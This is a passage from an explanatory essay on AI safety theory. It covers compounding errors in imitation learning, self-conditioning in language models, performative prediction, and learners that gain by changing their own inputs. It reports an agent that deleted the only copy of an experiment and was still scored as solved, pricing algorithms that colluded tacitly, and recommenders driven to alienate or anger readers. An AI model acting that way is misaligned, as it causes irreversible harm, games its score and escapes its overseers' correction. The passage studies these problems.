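$$\text{extra cost} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R$ is at most $T$, and the extra cost grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given. A longer recording contains more examples of the same rule, so $\varepsilon$ itself can fall as the runs get longer.

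The result holds only if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same parameters govern every step. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, its shortfall again grows with the square of the task's length. This can also happen if the expert acts partly at random. When the conditions hold, DAgger has no general advantage over plain imitation. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

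Their proof counts exact agreements with the expert, which makes sense for a menu of actions but not for a steering angle. A learner can come extremely close to the expert's angle without ever matching it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that in such cases errors can grow much faster than the square. They studied stable systems, in which the effect of any single nudge dies away exponentially, so one might expect small errors to die away too. But they constructed tasks in which a learner that sees only demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy has, in the worst case, an error in use of at least

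$$C\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\ \text{a fixed cap}\}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_n$ reflects the error achievable on the expert's data after $n$ demonstrations, and $C$ is a constant. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

The construction uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own world but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which world it is in. If it copies the wrong corrections, each one enlarges the error it responds to. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to less final error than any of the learned policies.

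Some popular robotics techniques avoid this exponential growth in errors. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions in a row before observing the situation again, so it has fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But if the system itself is unstable, like a pole balanced on a fingertip, then on some tasks no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth. These are worst cases, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested didn't show such growth, although it also had continuous actions.

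### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language model chooses its next words based on its context, which is the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. Its mistakes therefore become part of the situation it has to respond to, even if nothing outside the conversation changes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes further mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

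If a model had the same chance $p$ of success on each turn, it would complete $t$ turns without error with probability $p^t$. Raising $p$ from 99 to 99.9 percent would then increase the number of turns it could complete without error half the time from 69 to 693. Sinha and colleagues found that the chance of success on each turn fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

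The decline could have been due to the length of the conversation or to the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, including in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because these models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

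Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may direct a model towards succeeding at the task instead of continuing the text, or that it may help that the model works out each turn without seeing its earlier reasoning. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, partly because the checks contained mistakes. Self-conditioning is therefore a product of how some models are trained, and a superintelligence would not necessarily have it.

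Adding numbers is much simpler than most of what agents now do. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For the software and computer tasks, the data also labelled every step as right or wrong:

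| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a difficult stretch of a task could cause both. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause, since they inserted the errors themselves. But the runs do show that, in realistic work, agents solved the task only 30.5 percent of the time after a first mistake.

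Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. The software agents overlooked 76 percent of their mistakes in their own reasoning but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of their tasks, and they had much less feedback to confirm that a fix had worked. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to survive in a simulated world, found similarly that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but did badly at long chains of steps when no error message prompted them.

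Feedback can also hinder an agent. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a command they have just seen fail. A retry goes better if the failed attempt is removed from the context, but this also removes the information about what went wrong.

### Whether a superintelligence could recover

A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer errors per step than these models, but people would also give it much longer tasks. If a task becomes ten times as long, a learner that can't recover from errors needs an error rate a hundred times lower to keep $T^2\varepsilon$ the same, while a learner that recovers at once needs a rate only ten times lower. The ability to recover is therefore a more certain protection than greater reliability.

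Mistakes of skill tend to cause failures that expose them, so a superintelligence would probably recover from them well, and $u$ in DAgger's guarantee would be small. But if the superintelligence chose the malaria implant where informed overseers would have wanted the vaccine, malaria would still disappear, and nothing in the health data would prompt a correction. Even an overseer who noticed couldn't reopen the clinics and retrain their staff in a few steps, so $u$ would be large.

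Agents already take some actions that nobody can undo. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. They audited all the runs and found 65 unsafe actions, 75 percent of which were irreversible.

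Training a superintelligence with DAgger would mean letting it make choices like the implant and then asking people for the right action in each situation that followed. Letting it make those choices is acceptable only if the mistakes are survivable and reversible, the same limit Carlsmith places on testing. Asking people works only if they can still tell what the right action is, which becomes harder if the system has changed them too.

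Machines might help with the labelling. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a run, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of the software and computer-use runs. But a small model they trained on labelled runs did better than all six, and this ability carried over to scientific work it had never seen. This is encouraging, but the small model learned from labels that people could supply, for runs that averaged about 30 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at correcting without outside help.

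A simple program can detect some mistakes without an expert to label them. *DeLoop* (2026) does this for loops, in which an agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same result. Training Qwen3-8B to avoid its own loops reduced the share of runs that contained one from 57.3 to 6.1 percent. This method works because a loop is visible in the record of the run, whereas the choice of the implant would look like any other successful decision.

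## Whether repeated retraining can catch up with a world that reacts

DAgger stopped the kart from falling because the track stayed the same while the kart learned to drive on it. But a navigation app that congests the roads it recommends changes the traffic it was trained on. When its engineers retrain it on the new traffic, the new version sends drivers somewhere else and the traffic changes again, so they are always fitting the app to traffic that its previous version helped to cause.

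*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) showed that even when the system itself causes the shift, repeated retraining can reach a point where it no longer changes the system, though engineers often treat this kind of retraining as endless. Whether it reaches that point depends mostly on how strongly the world reacts.

### From a model to the data it produces

The theory starts from the distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Suppose a bank predicts which borrowers will default. Then $\theta$ contains the weights its model gives to income, existing debts and so on, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes the bank's applicants and their repayments after it starts using those weights. Applicants may use their credit cards differently to look safer. Borrowers whom the model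 rates as risky pay a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

The sensitivity of the map, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. A map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Here $\|\theta-\theta'\|$ is the distance between the two sets of parameters, and $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other if they were piles of earth. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the data don't react to the model, as ordinary machine learning assumes.

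Repeated retraining then follows a simple rule:

$$L_t(\theta_{t+1}) = \min_{\theta} L_t(\theta)$$

The engineers deploy model $\theta_t$ and collect data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. For each possible model $\theta$, they compute $L_t(\theta)$, its average loss on those data, where the loss is a penalty for errors, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. They then switch to the model with the lowest average loss, $\theta_{t+1}$. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model, which means that it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

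### When retraining settles

Suppose the organisers of a free festival publish an attendance forecast every year, and some people go because they expect a crowd. If the forecast is $\theta$ thousand, mean attendance is $10 + \varepsilon\theta$ thousand. The organisers set each new forecast equal to the last mean, which minimises squared error.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the first forecast is 10 thousand, the number of people who come when there is no forecast. That forecast attracts another 5 thousand people, so the next one is 15 thousand, and the one after that is 17.5 thousand. The forecasts settle at 20 thousand, which is stable because a forecast of 20 thousand brings exactly $10 + 10$ thousand people. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the forecasts run 10, 25, 47.5 thousand and never settle. Mathematically, there is still a stable forecast at minus 20 thousand, but retraining moves away from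 it.

If people avoid crowds instead, the forecasts alternate above and below the stable value. When each thousand people in the forecast keeps 500 away, the successive forecasts are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25 thousand, and they approach about 6.67 thousand.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the loss is $\beta$-smooth and $\gamma$-strongly convex, retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever

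$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Strong convexity means that a graph of the loss against the model's parameters is a bowl that curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so there is a single best model and the loss rises quickly as we move away from it. Smoothness means that the slope of the bowl changes by at most $\beta$ when the data or the parameters move by one unit. Low sensitivity means that similar models produce similar data.

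If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta\varepsilon$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, its lowest point then moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$. If that number is below 1, each retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 1. That is why the festival forecasts settled with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ but not with $\varepsilon = 1.5$.

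Just below the threshold, retraining takes a long time to settle. If each retraining halves the distance to the stable model, ten retrainings reduce it a thousandfold. If each removes a tenth of the distance, the same reduction takes 66 retrainings, and if each removes a hundredth, it takes almost 690. The world also has to react before each retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust to a new navigation app within hours, while a bank may wait years for applicants to learn how its model works. They know of no solution when a world that reacts slowly is the only source of data.

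Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is $\beta y\theta$, where $\theta$ must lie between −1 and 1 and the outcome $y$ is $\varepsilon\theta$. For a given outcome, the graph of this loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, so the best model is always at one end of the range. When $\theta$ is positive, so is $y$, and the lowest loss is at −1. But deploying −1 makes $y$ negative, which moves the lowest loss to 1. Retraining then jumps between the two ends forever, for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

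### When the world reacts in jumps

A sensitivity limit rules out sudden jumps, where two almost identical predictions can lead to quite different outcomes. Such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. For example, public schools in the United States often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites an analysis of Wisconsin's schools in which the chance of graduating jumped at the cutoff, with students just below it doing better than those just above.

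Retraining may never settle on one model, as in an extreme case from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to a school. Suppose the school helps only the students its model predicts will drop out, and that every student who gets help graduates and every student who doesn't drops out. If the model predicts that everyone will graduate, nobody gets help and everyone drops out. The retrained model then predicts that everyone will drop out, so everyone gets help and graduates. The predicted chance of graduating alternates between 1 and 0 with each retraining, and no single model is stable.

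Even without jumps, a strong reaction can make a stable model very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that just past the threshold, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is unlikely to have a fast algorithm. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly, as in the festival example, though the hard cases have many parameters instead of one. They also proved that any method that learns about the world only through retraining needs exponentially many retrainings in the worst case.

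Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting an institution choose at random among several models. An institution's regret is the total loss of the models it used minus the total loss of the best single model it could have chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm has regret per round that shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that a random mixture of the successive models from any such algorithm approaches performative stability, however the world reacts. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the data that came in. Those data came from distributions that the models produced, and luck in the individual samples averages out.

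One such algorithm, if the loss is strongly convex, is retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. At the imaginary school, this makes the predictions converge to one half. Farina and Perdomo think their result explains why ordinary learning methods don't cause runaway feedback.

But the students may not benefit from this stability. As the predictions hover around the cutoff, the school gives help about half the time, and about half the students drop out. They would do better under a forecaster that rated every student certain to drop out, because everyone would then get help and graduate, even though every prediction would be wrong.

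### How a stable model can be the worst one

A stable model can also be bad by the institution's own measure. Suppose the organisers of the festival with $\varepsilon = 1.5$ never forecast more than 100 thousand people. Retraining raises the forecast to 100 thousand and keeps it there, because that is the permitted forecast closest to the 160 thousand people who then come. Yet of all the forecasts from 0 to 100 thousand, it has the largest error when each is compared with the attendance it would produce.

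The same can happen below the threshold, where retraining is guaranteed to settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model. The example is abstract, but we can read it as a bus company that runs $\theta$ buses with $z$ passengers each, earns $\theta z$, and pays costs of $\theta^2/2$. More frequent buses attract more people, so $z = 0.75\,\theta$.

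The company starts with 10 buses and counts 7.5 passengers on each. At that number of passengers per bus, 7.5 buses would be the most profitable, so it cuts the service to 7.5 (the units could be hundreds of buses). Passengers per bus then fall to about 5.6, and the company cuts again. Each cut is correct given the latest data, but the company ends up with no buses and no profit. If it had kept all 10, its profit would have been $75 - 50 = 25$.

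In this example $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the sensitivity of 0.75 is below the threshold. Miller and colleagues showed that retraining leads to the worst model in their example whenever $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$. This happens because retraining fits the latest data without accounting for how a different model would change them.

Perdomo and colleagues have a reassuring result for weak reactions. Every stable model lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every performatively optimal one, where $L_z$ is how steeply the loss can change with the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted. For the bus company, this limit is 15 buses, which rules nothing out because the fleet has only 10.

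Sometimes a stable model is also the best one. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, describe a forecast of travel times that drivers use to choose a route. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather and rain would add 15, but each minute the forecast adds to the dry-weather time keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is 40 minutes, because forecasting 10 extra minutes cuts the trip from 45 minutes to 40. No other forecast would have a lower error.

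Accuracy statistics may not show which kind of stable model an institution has. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 percent of the days for which it gives a 70 percent chance of rain. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass very demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible loss.

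### A world with a memory

The distribution map assumes that deploying the same model at two different times has the same effect. This doesn't hold for a bank's applicants, because what they do this year depends on the debts and habits they built up under last year's model.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, $d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$. The new distribution $d_t$ depends on both the current model and the previous distribution. In their version of the theorem, retraining settles if

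$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

For squared error, this lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/2.

We can see why if festival-goers also respond to last year's attendance. Suppose attendance is 10 thousand, plus $\varepsilon$ times last year's attendance, plus $\varepsilon$ times the forecast. The forecast equals last year's attendance, so it counts twice. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, attendance would settle at 25 thousand if it depended only on the forecast. When it also depends on last year's attendance, the forecasts go from 10 thousand to 22 thousand to 36.4 thousand and keep growing without limit.

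In this example, retraining also fails if the organisers keep each forecast until attendance stops changing. If they hold the forecast at $\theta$, attendance eventually settles at $25 + 1.5\,\theta$ thousand. By waiting, they face the crowd's full reaction, which is well above the threshold for retraining.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying a new model after every data point with collecting many data points before each deployment. In their simulations, waiting generally worked better when the world reacted strongly to the model, but worse when it reacted weakly.

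Some people may also fare worse than others while a world with memory adjusts. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants, each a copy of the same 18,357 people from a real credit dataset. The first group reacted to the bank's current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. At a moderate strength of reaction, the first group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the third over the first ten rounds. Waiting for all the groups to catch up before retraining only reduced the gap to 2.09 percent. The gap later disappeared, but applicants the bank had already turned down would still have gone without the loan.

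Brown and colleagues warn that an institution has no clear way to check whether the world follows a fixed transition map, or how sensitive that map is. Farina and Perdomo's theorem doesn't require such a map, because it covers data that depend in any way on the whole history of models. But it gives a weaker guarantee, which is that the sequence of models does about as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data, even though the data may never stabilize.

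### When other actors adapt too

So far, one institution has been learning while everyone else reacted by a rule. Trivedi and colleagues consider people, institutions and algorithms that pursue aims of their own. They use the term endogenous non-stationarity for what happens when deploying a policy changes how the world works, or what the policy earns, because others respond to it. The result is a train-test-deploy gap,

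$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

where $J_{\text{train}}$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ on historical data and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is its performance once others have adapted. Holding back some of the historical data as a test doesn't reveal this gap, because the people in those data were not responding to $\pi$ either.

The self-undermining property is an extreme form of the gap. A policy has it when the change that would most improve its performance in training makes its performance in deployment worse:

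$$\nabla J_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

Suppose a pension fund buys shares on the first of every month, and a trading program learns to buy just before it and sell to it at a higher price. Let $\theta$ be how heavily the program trades on this pattern, and let $a$ be how much the fund has varied its dates in response. The program earns $\theta(1-a)$. In the historical data the fund hasn't adapted, so $a = 0$ and the program seems to earn $\theta$, which makes trading more heavily look better.

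In deployment, the fund notices its losses and responds with $a = \theta/2$. The program now earns $\theta - \theta^2/2$. This peaks at $\theta = 1$, where the program earns half of what it would have earned in training, and falls to zero at $\theta = 2$. Training would keep increasing $\theta$ past 1, even though each increase lowers what the program earns in deployment.

Trivedi and colleagues' proof separates two effects of increasing $\theta$. The direct effect is what the program gains if nobody reacts any further, here $1 - a$. The indirect effect is what it loses because the fund adapts more, here $\theta/2$. Their sum is

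$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \left(1-\frac{\theta}{2}\right) - \frac{\theta}{2} = 1-\theta$$

In general, the property appears when others adapt strongly enough for the indirect effect to outweigh the direct one.

Internet search is a real example of this. Early search engines could judge a page partly by the links pointing to it, because people mostly linked to pages they found useful. Once a high rank became valuable, spammers created links to exploit the rule, and links became a worse sign of quality. Trivedi and colleagues describe a decades-long contest in which each change to a ranking algorithm quickly leads to new tools for getting around it. Search engines still work only because their engineers keep changing them.

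The proof also assumes that other actors' adaptations hurt the system, but they don't always. If drivers brake more gently because an insurer monitors them, the insurer may pay fewer claims. One of Trivedi and colleagues' own examples is a more troubling exception. In experiments with simulated markets, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Each seller profited from the way rival algorithms adapted, while customers paid more.

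Having many learners also makes it harder to guarantee that retraining will settle. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem that retraining converges if the squares of the learners' values of $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ add up to less than 1. If every learner has a value of 0.5, the theorem covers three learners but not four, although each would settle if it were the only learner. Their mixture result holds for any number of learners, but it guarantees only that no learner could do better by switching, on its own, to another fixed model. The pricing algorithms could meet that condition while overcharging everyone.

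Little is known about how strong these reactions are outside simulations. When Kehrenberg and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of nobody who had collected a distribution map from real deployments. To collect one, a bank would have to lend under many different models, including bad ones, and wait for the results of each. That would be expensive and possibly unethical, and the bank would still learn nothing about the models it hadn't tried.

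### What the theory implies for a superintelligence

The convergence theorem is less likely to apply the more powerful a system is. In Lee and Zrnic's formula, a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from a world the model doesn't affect, and this share dampens the reaction. If half the people at the festival with $\varepsilon = 1.5$ ignore the forecast, the effective sensitivity is 0.75 and the forecasts settle. If only a fifth ignore it, the effective sensitivity is 1.2 and the forecasts don't settle. A superintelligence that ran most of a country's medicine would leave very little of the health data unaffected.

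The other conditions look doubtful too. Small differences in such a system's policy could have large, sudden effects. For example, the choice between a malaria vaccine and an implant could decide whether clinics stay open. Legislatures can also respond abruptly, since a law either passes or it doesn't. The effects of earlier versions of the system would persist, so a retrained version that preferred the vaccine would find the clinics already closed. And the loss of a large neural network isn't convex in its parameters, let alone strongly convex. Retraining might still succeed, because the conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

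The result on exponentially many retrainings applies to methods that learn about the world only by retraining. A superintelligence might not need this trial and error, because it could also reason about how people would react. Miller and colleagues propose a simple version of this for ordinary models, in which the learner first estimates the distribution map and then picks the model that will do best under it. A bus company that did this would keep its buses. But a system that uses such a map chooses what the world will be like as well as what to predict, and the loss it minimises may leave out most of what people care about. The loss for the school's model, for example, had no term for whether students graduated.

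It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would undermine itself in the way Trivedi and colleagues describe. A stronger system may give others more reason to adapt, but they must also be able to. The pension fund could protect itself because it could see its losses and change its dates. If it could respond only a tenth as strongly, with $a = \theta/20$, the program's earnings would peak at $\theta = 10$ instead of 1, and that peak would be ten times as high. A superintelligence with no effective rivals could be in the same position as the program.

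A system can cause a large shift even when people push back weakly, because it can also change the world directly. But weak pushback deprives developers of a warning. When search results fill with spam, engineers can see that something is wrong and change the ranking. If the people affected by a medical superintelligence no longer understood it well enough to resist or work around it, its predictions about them could become very accurate, and each retraining would change it less. Its developers would see the same steady numbers if everyone were content.

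## When a learning system gains by changing its own inputs

The bus company's cuts changed its later passenger counts, but its retraining did not favour cuts for having that effect. Other training procedures do favour a system for changing its own inputs, even when no engineer intends it.

Suppose a company runs twenty copies of a news recommender that predicts partisans' clicks better than moderates'. Each copy has its own readers, and every month the company replaces the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most accurate. One copy happens to favour inflammatory articles. Its moderate readers leave, so its accuracy rises and the company duplicates it. After a year, most of the copies favour inflammatory articles, though none of them planned this and the company selected only for accuracy.

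### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues use four terms to describe how a learner relates to an opportunity like this. One is "incentive", which a learner has if the behaviour would improve its score. Any recommender that predicts some readers better than others has an incentive to drive away the ones it predicts less well.

A learner's incentive to change its own inputs is hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist. For example, a recommender might learn only from whether each reader clicked on the article it showed them. Its training then gives it no information about how today's article affects next month's audience.

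An incentive for a behaviour is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would perform that behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it does perform the behaviour. A learner that recommends articles may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it can't learn which articles drive people away, or because changing readers' interests earns more reward.

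Machine learning already depends on hiding some incentives from the learner. A model could get a perfect test score by memorising the answers, so engineers keep the test data out of its training. The incentive to memorise remains, but the learner can't discover it. Krueger and colleagues worry about cases where engineers depend on hiding an incentive without knowing it. A routine change to the learning algorithm could then reveal the incentive, even if the score stays the same.

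### Two small tests

A complicated system may fail to exploit an incentive only because it is too weak. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tasks simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero on the next step. A prediction of 0.5 adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the expected squared error on the current step. The error avoided on the next step equals the other number's variance, so the learner gains overall if that variance is more than 0.25. It passes the test if it keeps predicting zero anyway.

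The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next, whatever the agent did last round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues made the agent myopic by training it only on the present round's reward. A myopic agent should defect, so cooperation counts as failure, because it shows that the agent has learned to improve its own future situation when its designers meant it to ignore the future.

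With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to find good settings for a learning algorithm. It trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners were still myopic and the scoring rule was the same, but they now often failed. Failures were more common in large populations, which are more likely to contain a learner that happens to act in ways that raise its later scores. They were also more common when the intervals were short, which gave the method more chances to copy such a learner.

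### How a short-sighted learner ends up investing in the future

One explanation is that population-based training selects over a longer period than the learners optimize for, so a learner that cooperates early in that period may have a higher score at the end. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusted the myopic learners to increase their total reward over a set number of steps. The learners again came to cooperate, but only if the total covered more than one step.

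Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also picks up a correlation between an agent's present policy and its past actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it is probably benefiting now. Suppose five agents all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 0.5, and the method replaces another agent with a copy of it. But on the next step, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its score to −0.5, which is worse than the cooperators' scores. A defector's advantage therefore lasts only one step, which makes it hard for defection to spread.

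The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action and usually chooses the action with the higher average. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperation can look as good as defection.

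Krueger and colleagues tried this with a myopic Q-learner that acted at random 10 percent of the time. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, and in a larger set it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. These failures persisted when the runs were extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps. But they appeared only when the agent started with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as its previous action. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. These results show that a myopic learner can fail, but not that it usually does.

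### The simulated news recommender

The tests are deliberately artificial, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network chose which article to put at the top of the page. Readers became more interested in any topic they saw there (concept shift) and visited more often if they liked the article (covariate shift). Twenty recommenders learned in parallel. In some runs, population-based training selected the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

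With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, usually collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Greater accuracy could explain some of this, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared shift at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

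The simulation shows that changing the training method can increase the drift, even when the measure of success stays the same. It doesn't measure how much real recommenders change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues built the drift into it. The results also depended on a roughly even mix of readers at the start and on that mix changing faster than individual interests.

### Moving learners between environments

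Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner takes one step in its own copy of the environment, then moves to the next copy. In the dilemma, the benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the agent that arrives after it. This makes a rival look better, so population-based training no longer favours cooperators. The method needs enough copies that no learner returns to an earlier copy before the next round of selection.

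In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was the dilemma with only ten agents and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the news simulation failed, making no significant difference to the drift under population-based training. All the copies start with the same readers, but the readers in each copy soon change in different ways, so a recommender that moves to another copy finds readers with different tastes, for whom different articles work best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping at first slowed both learning and drift, but later made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

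Context swapping also requires many interchangeable environments that don't affect one another. A company can run twenty copies of a simulated audience, but a superintelligence that manages a country's medical care has no copies of that country to swap between.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

Engineers can also look for an incentive before they train anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its score, and the rest for other features of the world. A recommender that shows posts and earns clicks has this diagram:

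$$\text{posts} \to \text{opinion} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{clicks}$$

Posts can earn clicks directly, because people like them, or indirectly, by changing the user's opinion. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a feature if it could raise its score by influencing that feature. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the feature to the score. In this example, a path leads from the choice of posts through the user's opinion to clicks.

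The formal definition compares two expected scores. Let $U$ be the agent's score, $X$ the feature and $\pi^*$ any best policy. There is an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for some decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \ne \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the score the agent would get if it acted as usual but $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would have given it. Suppose political posts make users angry, and angry users click on them 80 percent of the time. Users who had kept the calm opinions that apolitical posts produce would click on the same political posts only 50 percent of the time. The two scores differ, so the recommender has an incentive to make people angry. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through it.

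Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by changing the score. The recommender would be scored on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than on actual clicks. Making the user angry would then not raise its score. But the separate model must predict what the original user would click on. If it learns from users whom earlier posts have already changed, the score will again depend on how posts change users.

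The diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can't show how strong a possible incentive is. It also requires engineers to know what affects what, and it works less well when those relationships change over time. A superintelligence that transformed a health system would change many of those relationships.

### Ignoring gains that pass through people

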